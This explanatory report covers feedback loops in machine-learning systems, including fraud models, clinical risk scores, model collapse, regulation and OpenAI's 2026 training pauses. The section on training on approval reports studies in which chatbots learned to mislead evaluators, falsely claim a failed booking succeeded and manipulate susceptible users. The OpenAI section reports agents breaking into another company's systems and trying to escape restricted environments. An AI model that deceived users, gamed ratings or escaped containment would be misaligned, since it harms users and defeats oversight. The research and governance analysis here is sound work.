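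Developers of real tools have begun to take this into account. Family doctors in Scotland can see a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission to hospital, and may act to reduce that risk. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies such actions as a potential problem for the score's fourth version, because doctors already had the third version's scores. This shows that the conditions for a loop exist in practice, but not how large its effect is.

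### Training on approval

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, the chatbot's answers shape the ratings. The chatbot can get a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem or by persuading the user that it has.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to imitate their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

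In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win evaluators' approval, then asked people to check the answers within a few minutes. Training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The effect would probably have been smaller if people had had time to check carefully.

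In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by language models. A booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In other tests, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, and the chatbot learned to manipulate those users while treating the others normally. A check on average behaviour would easily miss this. Real users may be harder to fool, or may eventually notice the missing booking and change their rating.

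The best-known case in a released product is the GPT-4o update, though user ratings were only one of its changes.

### Models trained on AI-generated text

The internet text that language models learn from now includes a lot written by earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write new text. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy on that text alone and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

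Training each model on the previous model's output can cause model collapse, in which rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained on a sample without the phrase is unlikely to produce it, so the next model probably won't learn it either.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the generated data to everything collected so far. Replacement led to collapse in their language models and in models that generate images and molecules, while accumulation avoided it. For a simple linear model they could prove the difference. With replacement, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first model, which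 learned from real data only. With accumulation, it is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, and this sum never exceeds about 1.64. After twelve generations, the error has grown twelvefold with replacement and by at most 56% with accumulation.

Accumulation also makes the training set grow with every generation, so training on all of it takes more and more compute. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues kept all the data but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size. The models still got worse, but more slowly than when new data replaces the old.

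Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*. In their mathematical model, if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops improving the result. This is compatible with the finding about accumulation because the two teams use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether the model falls short of one trained entirely on real data, which can happen even if its errors are stable. A position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict.

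Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway collapse in these experiments, but some quality may still be lost. The evidence comes from proofs and fairly small models, and most of the experiments left out the filtering that developers do before training. OpenAI's goblins spread between real models in a similar way but were a much milder problem.

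## Detecting and breaking feedback loops

A developer can keep human writing apart from its models' output only if it knows which is which. The hypothetical bank has the same problem with its fraud records, because its own model has shaped many of them. To find out which ones, the bank has to trace every route by which the model's output returns to the training data.

### Mapping the routes

Staff start with everything the model produces or triggers, and follow each item until it reaches a column, a label or the choice of rows for a later training run. The map for the fraud model might look like this:

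| What the model triggers | How it gets back into the training data | What the bank can measure |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | The payment never goes through, so its label depends on the cardholder's answer | Share of refused payments with no answer |
| A refusal | It adds to the card's count of recent refusals, which the next model uses | How much scores change when that count is set to zero |
| A passcode request | A thief gives up, and the bank records no fraud | Share of payments abandoned at that point |
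| Repeated refusals | Honest customers leave, taking their payments with them | Account closures after refusals |
| A score on an investigator's screen | The investigator confirms fraud more readily when the score is high | Verdicts on similar cases with the score hidden |
| A score sent to the lending department | A customer loses an overdraft and spends differently | A list of everyone who receives the scores |

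The Dutch benefits office kept scores from influencing its investigators by hiding the scores from staff, but it could not reconstruct who else had used them. A data team may not know about such uses either, so people from other departments need to help map where scores are used.

Some routes deserve more effort than others. Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating a model's influence on its own data as low, medium or high, and rating the consequences of that influence on the same scale. At the bank, refusals clearly come first, because they remove four fifths of the fraud from the payments that go through. Account closures probably matter less.

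### What to log for each payment

To correct for a loop later, the bank must know what the model decided, what the bank did, and how likely the bank was to do it. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 conference talk, describes a log of this kind at the payments company Stripe. If the invented bank blocks scores above 0.2 but releases a random 2% of those payments, three entries might read:

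| Score | Model's decision | Chance of going ahead | What the bank did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Allow | 100% | Allowed it | Genuine |
| 0.31 | Block | 2% | Blocked it | Unknown unless the cardholder answers |
| 0.45 | Block | 2% | Released it | Fraud, reported on day 23 |

The bank should record the chance of release when it makes each decision, because staff will later change the threshold and the release rate. Each entry should also include the model's version and the label's source and date.

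Staff sometimes release a payment because a customer phones to complain. These customers are mostly honest, so the log must keep their payments separate from those released at random.

### Warning signs in the data

Manapat describes a team that trains a new fraud-detection model a year after its first, with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model does much worse in tests and then in use. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the second learned from records that lacked most of the fraud. Manapat argues that thieves adapting, which people often blame, does not explain such a dramatic fall.

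The bank might notice other signs:

- The fraud rate in the training data drops from 0.5% to 0.1% soon after a release, while customers report as many thefts as before.
- Measured precision climbs towards 100%, because the records count every block as a fraud.
- One kind of payment, such as gift cards bought abroad at night, stops having any known outcomes.
- Successive models alternate between flagging a group and ignoring it.

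Fairness tests can mislead too. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system in which nobody checks the cases that the model flags. It compared false positive rates for older and younger people calculated from the resulting unreliable records with the rates calculated from true labels, and concluded that teams should fix the missing labels before trying to guarantee fairness.

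These signs do not prove that the model caused the change. The small release is a better test. If payments change only among the 5% of customers on the new model, starting on the day of the switch, that model is the likely cause. The comparison can miss thieves' reactions, because a gang that learns a new trick will use it on all customers' cards.

Fybish and Susnjak also mention a detection method called CheckerBoard, which separates drift caused by the model from other drift. It requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose, and they warn that this may be infeasible or unethical.

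### Releasing a random sample

The most direct remedy is to let some blocked payments through at random and see which ones turn out to be fraudulent. If the bank releases 2% of its 10,000 blocked payments, and about 80 of those 200 are fraudulent, it can estimate how many frauds it blocked. Each released payment represents 50 blocked ones, so the estimate is about 80 × 50 = 4,000.

Chance affects which payments end up in the sample. For *N* blocked payments, of which the bank releases *n* and finds a share *s* to be fraudulent, the estimate with its 95% interval is roughly:

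frauds = N × [ s ± 1.96 × √( s × (1 − s) ÷ n ) ]

Here that is 10,000 × (0.4 ± 0.068), or about 3,300 to 4,700. A larger sample narrows the interval but lets more thefts through:

| Share released | Payments released | Frauds among them | Each stands for | Estimated frauds (95% interval) | Monthly cost at 100 euros a fraud | Monthly cost at 150 euros a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 100 | 3,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 euros | 6,000 euros |
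| 2% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 3,300 to 4,700 | 8,000 euros | 12,000 euros |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 20 | 3,600 to 4,400 | 20,000 euros | 30,000 euros |

Halving the interval takes four times as many releases. The bank could instead pool three months of a 2% sample, which gives about the same interval as one month at 5%, but some of the evidence would be older.

The 2% sample gives a tighter estimate of recall than of precision. With the 1,000 frauds that the model missed, the interval implies a recall between 77% and 82%, while precision could be anywhere from 33% to 47%. The release also has the small benefit of sparing about 120 honest customers a month from a refusal.

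The bank already learns about most blocked payments by asking cardholders, so it needs the sample mainly to check those answers and to cover people who never reply. Firms that cannot ask depend more on such a sample. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), online sellers commonly approve a fixed percentage of all transactions, whatever the model recommends. At the bank, this would have the same effect as the sample. A random 2% of all payments is 20,000, but the model would have allowed about 19,800 of them anyway, leaving about 200 that it would have blocked.

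A lender would pay far more for the same information. If it made 200 loans of 5,000 euros to applicants it would normally reject, and lost half the money on the 20% that defaulted, the sample would cost 100,000 euros and leave 40 people with a default on their records. Smaller loans would reduce the losses and the harm to borrowers, but people who repay 500 euros might not repay 5,000.

Thieves can exploit random release by retrying. A thief who tries the same card ten times has an 18% chance that at least one attempt falls in the 2% sample. Manapat recommends making one random choice for the whole payment session, so that the system releases or blocks all the attempts together. This also keeps the interval above valid, because it requires the sampled cases to be independent.

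### Weighting cases by their chance of being observed

The same reasoning works for training. The bank leaves out the blocked payments and gives each remaining payment a weight of 1 divided by its chance of going ahead, π. Log loss becomes:

L = −(1/N) × Σ (1/π) × [ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

where *N* is now the number of all payments, blocked ones included. A payment with a 2% chance of going ahead enters the sum one time in fifty and counts fifty times when it does, so on average it counts once. The weighted data contain 1,000 + 80 × 50 = 5,000 frauds in a million payments. That is the true rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.1% for approved payments alone.

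The bank can also vary the chance of release with the score. Manapat advises releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the top, where almost all are fraudulent. Suppose 6,000 of the blocked payments have moderate scores, of which 25% are fraudulent, and 4,000 have high scores, of which 62.5% are fraudulent. The bank could release 3% of the moderate group and 0.5% of the high one. It would still release 200 payments, but about 58 would be fraudulent instead of 80. At 150 euros per fraud, this would save about 3,400 euros a month.

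The saving makes the estimate of total fraud less certain. The bank now has only 20 payments from the high group, each representing 200, and the interval for total fraud widens to about 3,100 to 4,900. This sample suits a bank deciding whether to move its threshold, but it is a worse choice for measuring recall.

Very large weights can make the results useless. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a rolling 90 days jumped around. If a system releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000, so the estimate jumps when one enters or leaves the 90-day window. In training, one wrong label on such a payment counts as much as 10,000 ordinary errors. The bank can cap the weights, but it then undercounts the rarest cases. Weighting also can't correct for payments that have no chance of going ahead, for instance because a written rule always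 blocks them.

In return, one log can be used for many tests, while an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions in it. Manapat uses a small invented table to show how to estimate the results of a threshold of 62, or of a model that has never gone live, from records collected at a threshold of 50.

Stripe adapted the approach from work on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook. An advertising model has the same problem, because people can only click on the adverts the model shows them. Manapat gives no figures for how much the method improved Stripe's model, but the results for recommendation are clearer. In 2010, researchers at Yahoo tested ways of choosing news stories, using records of visitors who had been shown randomly picked stories. Their method, which took account of who was reading, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard one that did not.

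### A group outside the model's influence

The model's earlier decisions still affect the data on released payments. The card may already have several refusals on its record, and customers who left in annoyance are missing from the data. To avoid this, the bank could exempt a random 2% of its customers from the model. But a thief who found an unprotected card could empty it, so the bank would have to keep some written limits and change the group regularly.

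In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) worked out how many patients should be treated without a risk score so that their records can be used to update it. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia risk. Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores to lower their risk, so a score refitted to the resulting records would underestimate the risk these women face without aspirin. In the proposed scheme, doctors give a random group of women standard care without a score, and statisticians fit the next version to that group alone.

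The total expected harm for *N* women, with *n* of them held out, is:

total = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here *k₁* is the expected number of cases per woman without the score, and *k₂(n)* is the number per woman with a score fitted to *n* people. A larger group makes the next score better but leaves more women without one. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was 10,271, or 2.6%, with 8,172 expected cases. A second method gave 13,313, with 8,164 cases. Because the totals are nearly equal, the exact size seems to matter little, and the researchers recommend a group that is slightly too large over one that is too small.

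These figures are illustrative because the team lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data. Their formula also appears to assume that aspirin leaves 37% of the risk, although the trial they cite found that 63% remained. This assumption would exaggerate the score's benefit.

They argue on ethical grounds that without a holdout group, errors affect every patient who gets a score. They prove that if risks drift over time and inaccurate scores cause harm, the harm under the usual alternatives grows at least in proportion to the population. With a well-chosen holdout group, it can grow as slowly as the population raised to the power 2/3, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm.

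A held-out group of patients, treated without the score, stops being a useful comparison if doctors learn which patients the score tends to flag and treat the held-out ones accordingly. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having some doctors see only held-out patients. They cannot save money by using patients who received a score but no treatment instead, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated.

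### Correcting patrol records

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction for the runaway patrols in their urn model of policing. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball for the crime only if the second ball has the other district's colour.

Take the earlier example, in which a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in the red district and 11% of the time in the black one. If a share *b* of the balls is black, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are:

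- black: b × 0.11 × (1 − b)
- red: (1 − b) × 0.10 × b

The factor b × (1 − b) appears in both probabilities and cancels out, so the next new ball has a 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or 52.4%, chance of being black, whatever the urn contains. Patrols settle at that split, which matches the crime rates.

The correction discards about half the recorded crimes when the districts are evenly matched, and more when they are not. A police force could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols. Neither version helps with a district that gets no patrols. And if officers stop more people in one district, they will find more offences there even if the underlying crime rate is the same, and the corrected counts will still show a difference.

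### Marking records that a model produced

The bank could record the source of every label in its data: a cardholder's answer, a victim's report, an investigator's verdict or the model's own block. A data team could then use one filter to remove all the labels that came from the model's blocks. If investigators use a chatbot to draft case notes, the software can add the chatbot's name and version to each note, so that the bank can leave those notes out when it later fine-tunes a model. Leaving them out would reduce the risk of model collapse.

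Marking whether a record came from a person or a model is easy if software does it when someone creates the record, but very hard to do years later. Marking fails when people copy text from one system to another. It also fails when an investigator accepts the model's suggestion without reading the case, because the record then shows the model's verdict as a human one. The bank can detect this second failure by saving both the suggestion and the verdict. If an investigator agrees with the model in 99.9% of cases, those labels probably add little independent evidence.

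Text from outside a firm is harder to control. The European Union has applied transparency rules to AI systems since 2 August 2026, and a voluntary code of practice covers marking AI-generated content. These marks can help a firm identify AI-generated text that it collects from the internet, but unmarked text may still be AI-generated.

### Slower and smaller steps

A firm that cannot get data unaffected by its model can at least retrain more cautiously. It can wait until outcomes are complete, or it can move only part of the way from the old model to the new one, a method engineers call damping. Fybish and Susnjak describe research on related methods, such as adding a penalty during training that discourages large changes to the model.

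Suppose a group of patients has a 44% risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure without extra treatment, and each point of predicted risk leads staff to prevent 1.2 points of actual risk. A prediction of 25% therefore results in an actual rate of 14%. The hospital can adopt that figure as the next prediction or go only halfway to it:

| | Prediction with full retraining | Prediction with half steps |
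|---|---|---|
| First model | 25% | 25% |
| After one retraining | 14% | 19.5% |
| After two | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| After three | 11.4% | 20.0% |

With full retraining, the predicted risk swings more widely each time, while with half steps it settles at 20%. But 20% is the risk under treatment, less than half of the 44% these patients would face without it. In a similar example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable score might be 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than the patient needs.

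Damping also doesn't stop a loop that reinforces itself. If each extra point of predicted loan defaults caused 1.2 more points of actual defaults, half steps would only slow the growth. At the bank, half steps also make the model slower to learn new kinds of theft.

### Where random release is unacceptable

A hospital cannot ignore a random 2% of its blood pressure alarms, and an airline cannot let a random few aircraft fly with a suspected fault. The people put at risk have not agreed to it, and no benefit elsewhere compensates them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings everyone must get a score, and that scores there will be less accurate for everyone. They think a holdout group, whose members get no score, is easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care usually works well.

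Other methods can replace part of the lost information:

- **Checking more cases.** Staff can examine a random sample of the cases that the model did not flag, as the Dutch ministry suggested for benefits. Nobody loses protection, but the checks take staff time and intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. They do not show what would have happened to flagged cases without action.
- **Staggered introduction.** A hospital group can switch on a model in some hospitals months before others, in random order. The later hospitals supply unaffected data for a while, but only once.
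- **Randomising close calls.** Doctors can choose at random between two treatments when they consider both reasonable, with the patient's consent. The results apply only to patients near the borderline.
- **Recording the response.** Staff can log what they did after each alarm, and analysts can estimate the risk without it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is enough in complex settings, because it is hard to tell how far a score influenced a decision.

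In policing, whether randomisation is acceptable depends on what the force randomises. Sending a tenth of patrols to randomly chosen streets provides information about neglected districts with modest drawbacks. Random searches would subject people to suspicion without grounds, and releasing a random share of dangerous suspects would put others at risk. Residents' reports can also provide some of the missing information about neglected districts.

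### What Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires

The robustness rules in *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act require developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Developers must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

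The article does not define continued learning, so it is again unclear whether the rule covers models that staff retrain by hand. A credit model retrained once a quarter may fall outside it, even though the model has the same feedback loop. Its developer would still have to look for such biases in the training data under Article 10. The rule also covers only "biased" outputs, without saying whether that means discrimination or any systematic error. If it means discrimination, the rule might not cover a loop that gradually made a model miss more fraud among all groups.

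Lawyers and researchers have criticised this part of the Act as vague. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the definition of robustness and the related rules are not specific enough, and says the planned technical standards may add little detail. Article 15(4) does not specify a remedy or limit how strong a remaining feedback loop may be.

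A developer of credit-scoring software could reasonably respond by mapping the feedback loops, logging each applicant's chance of approval, having a small random sample of loans made to people the model would reject, and weighting the training data accordingly. If it judged the sample too harmful to borrowers, it could document why and explain what it uses instead. The lenders make the loans and hold the repayment records, so the developer would have to require the log and the sample in its contracts. A developer that wants a year of outcomes from the random sample before the duties start on 2 December 2027 would need to begin collecting them by December 2026.

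## What executives and boards must decide

A random release sample costs the invented bank about 12,000 euros a month in thefts that its model would have stopped. The data team can calculate that figure, but someone with authority over the bank's money and its treatment of customers has to decide whether the information is worth the loss. Running a learning system involves several choices like this.

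### Five decisions to take out of the data team's hands

At the bank, the list might look like this:

| Decision | The question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Should training count every theft equally, or by the amount stolen? | Executive committee |
| Tolerable errors | How many honest payments may the bank refuse to stop one more theft? | Executive committee, within the board's limits |
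| Overruling the gate | May a candidate that failed a test go live anyway? | Heads of payments and risk, who must both sign |
| Spending on checks | How much money goes to validation and released payments? | Board, as a separate budget |
| Stopping | Who can switch off the model or halt a training run? | Any duty manager, but only the head of risk can allow a restart |

The first decision ends up as a line of code, but it affects which customers the bank protects. If the data team weights each theft by its amount, the model will concentrate on large thefts and let more small ones through. That reduces the bank's losses, but a customer who loses 40 euros from a nearly empty account may suffer more than one who loses 400 from a full one. At the American hospital, using cost as the label likewise affected who got extra care.

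Suppose lowering the fraud model's threshold would block 20,000 payments a month instead of 10,000 and catch 4,400 frauds instead of 4,000. At 150 euros each, the extra 400 frauds are worth 60,000 euros. The bank would also refuse another 9,600 honest payments, so the change pays only if a wrong refusal costs less than 6.25 euros. A data scientist can calculate that limit but not how much it matters to a customer when a card is refused at a supermarket till, and most of that harm never appears in the bank's accounts.

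Checks need their own budget because the benefits go to someone else. Twelve runs through the pipeline and the gate cost the bank 240,000 euros a year, and the 2% release sample adds 144,000. The total is about 5% of the 7.2 million euros of fraud that the model stops. The released thefts count against this year's fraud losses, while the better training data helps next year's model, so a fraud manager under pressure to cut losses would drop the sample first.

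A duty manager can safely be allowed to stop the model because a mistaken stop costs little. The model prevents about 830 euros of fraud in an average hour, and the old written rules would catch some of that while it was off. Restarting is riskier because the fault may still be there. The same reasoning applies to training runs, although stopping a large one can cost far more.

### When the approver is paid by the metric

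Suppose the bank pays the head of card payments a quarterly bonus for refusing fewer honest customers, and also lets her approve new versions of the model. On 1 October she considers a candidate that blocks only 5,000 payments a month:

| | Current model | Candidate | When the bank knows | Whose target it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments refused | 6,000 | 2,500 | Within days | Head of card payments |
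| Thefts let through | 1,000 | 2,500 | Up to 90 days later | Head of fraud |

The candidate costs the bank an extra 225,000 euros a month in thefts. The quarter ends on 31 December, but the bank cannot finish counting October's thefts until 29 January, so it may well pay the bonus before it has a complete figure for even the first month. She could approve the candidate in good faith, because she sees good news every day while the theft figures are still incomplete.

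The candidate model's recall is 50%, so it would fail any sensible gate. The gate protects the bank only if she cannot overrule it alone. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025 and released the GPT-4o update because users liked it, although its expert testers had doubts.

One global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues interviewed wrote such limits into its lending process. For each use of AI, a committee recorded the risk tier, the controls required for that tier, and who could approve changes to the model and under what conditions. The bank then built these requirements into its credit approval system, so relationship managers could not skip validation, and any exception needed explicit approval from both the business and risk sides.

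The invented bank could add an expiry date to each exception, limit the candidate model to 5% of customers in the meantime, and report every exception to the board. If managers override the gate four times in twelve months, the directors should ask whether the pass marks are wrong or the managers are ignoring them.

### The American guidance of April 2026

Bank supervisors have thought about these conflicts longer than most. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued joint guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

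The guidance defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. If the invented bank were American, the guidance would cover its fraud model, which turns payment records into a score. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a chatbot that explains refused payments to customers would not be covered. The bank's general risk management should still determine the controls for such tools.

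How much scrutiny a model deserves depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, for example from its complexity and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on how heavily the bank relies on the model and for what purpose. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to keep it on a list and watch whether its use grows. Banks should also consider the combined risk of their models, because several may share the same data or assumptions.

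The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need the skill to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Validation has three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's estimates compare with what later happened.
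- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, it may use the model earlier, provided it tells the people affected about the limitations and considers controls such as restricting the model's use. The agencies warn of conflicting incentives between developers and validators, but they do not require a separate validation department. They consider the rigour of the review more important to its quality than the organisational structure.

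The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that nobody independent ever checked the fraud model would have to show that this was unsafe, not just cite the guidance.

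The agencies argue that practices that suit one bank may not suit another, and a fixed checklist does tend to draw effort towards models that hardly matter. But a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer tell her managers that examiners will object to the missing tests. She needs senior backing, yet the guidance assigns no duties to a bank's directors. The 2011 version made the board and senior management responsible for establishing a strong framework.

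The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the three agencies, withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring at the same time. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

### Britain, Canada and models that recalibrate themselves

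In supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank's board to approve the bank's approach to model risk and decide how much of that risk to accept. It also expects a senior manager to take overall responsibility, and British regulators can hold senior managers personally to account. Canada's bank and insurance supervisor finalized its Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods.

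| | SR 26-2 (United States) | SS1/23 (United Kingdom) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets | Banks with permission to calculate capital needs with their own models | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Included among AI methods |
| Material rules that are not models | Excluded | Banks should consider similar controls | Depends on the definition of a model |
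| Who answers for model risk | Whoever the bank chooses | The board and a named senior manager | People in defined roles, such as owner and reviewer |

The British approach to rules would matter for a bank that relied on something like Robodebt's income averaging, which is too simple to count as a model under the American guidance but can do as much damage as one.

The British and Canadian documents also expect firms to take account of recalibration when they monitor models that recalibrate themselves. The American guidance mentions recalibration only as a repair that a bank might consider when a model performs badly, though it lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect how often to validate. Under that guidance, the bank has to decide for itself when an online version of the fraud model, which changes hundreds of times a day, has become a new model.

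The bank could limit how far the live model may differ from the last validated version. Each week it would run both on the same payments. If they disagreed on more than, say, 500 payments a month, the bank would freeze updates until an independent validator had examined the live model. Executives would have to choose the limit, because a lower one means more interruptions and a higher one means more unexamined change.

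### Zillow stops buying homes

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018. It used a pricing algorithm to help set cash offers, then renovated and resold the homes. To make money, it had to forecast prices several months ahead. According to its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032. It had bought 3,805 the quarter before.

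In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog in renovations. Two weeks later it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

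That was a model error, and perhaps an unavoidable one in the housing market of 2021, but managers had chosen how much money to risk on the forecast. If the write-down was proportional to purchases, buying at the previous quarter's pace would have reduced it to roughly 120 million dollars. Zillow was aiming for 5,000 purchases a month by 2024, so it had a reason to buy faster before it knew how large its errors could get.

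People may also have caused part of the error. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's prices to win more homes. Zillow contested this. If the allegation is right, retraining the algorithm would have left much of the problem in place.

Barton also had to decide whether to continue. He told investors that Zillow could have blamed unusual events, adjusted its models and pressed on, but he thought it naive to assume that such events would not recur. The data team could have estimated how much better a new model would be, but only the executives and directors could judge whether the company could survive being wrong again. They might have made that judgement earlier by limiting the money tied up in homes and raising the limit only after the forecasts had stayed accurate for several quarters.

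### OpenAI stops training

Zillow stopped using a model, whereas OpenAI repeatedly paused training in 2026. The first pauses followed a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a model still in development, prompted later pauses. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

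| What OpenAI stopped | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | The test results of early August | In stages |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The incident and the Astra results | After two weeks |
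| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | In September a research model gained limited internet access | 1 October, after 11 days |

OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the August pauses. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in force at the time, leaves such decisions to the chief executive or someone he designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without them. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remained the basis for managing its most serious risks.

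The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it let work continue where the new controls were in place. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company settled on the Critical rating by 1 September, after it had strengthened its safeguards. The framework could be read strictly to require a halt from 7 August, but nobody outside could hold the company to that reading, because the framework leaves the rating to the judgement of the advisory group and the leadership.

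*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out this weakness. It found that version better organised than its predecessor but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

The pauses were expensive, though OpenAI has published no total. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to products may have cost more, but outsiders cannot estimate it.

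OpenAI also gave some staff the power to stop work quickly. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to confirm a breach first, and they can act at night without a meeting of executives.

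OpenAI then changed its rules for when work on a model could continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new framework was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the same post says only that the advisory group "may" review such decisions.

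Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the September pause, during which its agents tried to escape their restricted environments and found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the groups had not verified the fixes (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

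The pauses show that a company can stop a costly run for weeks and restart it, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

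### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

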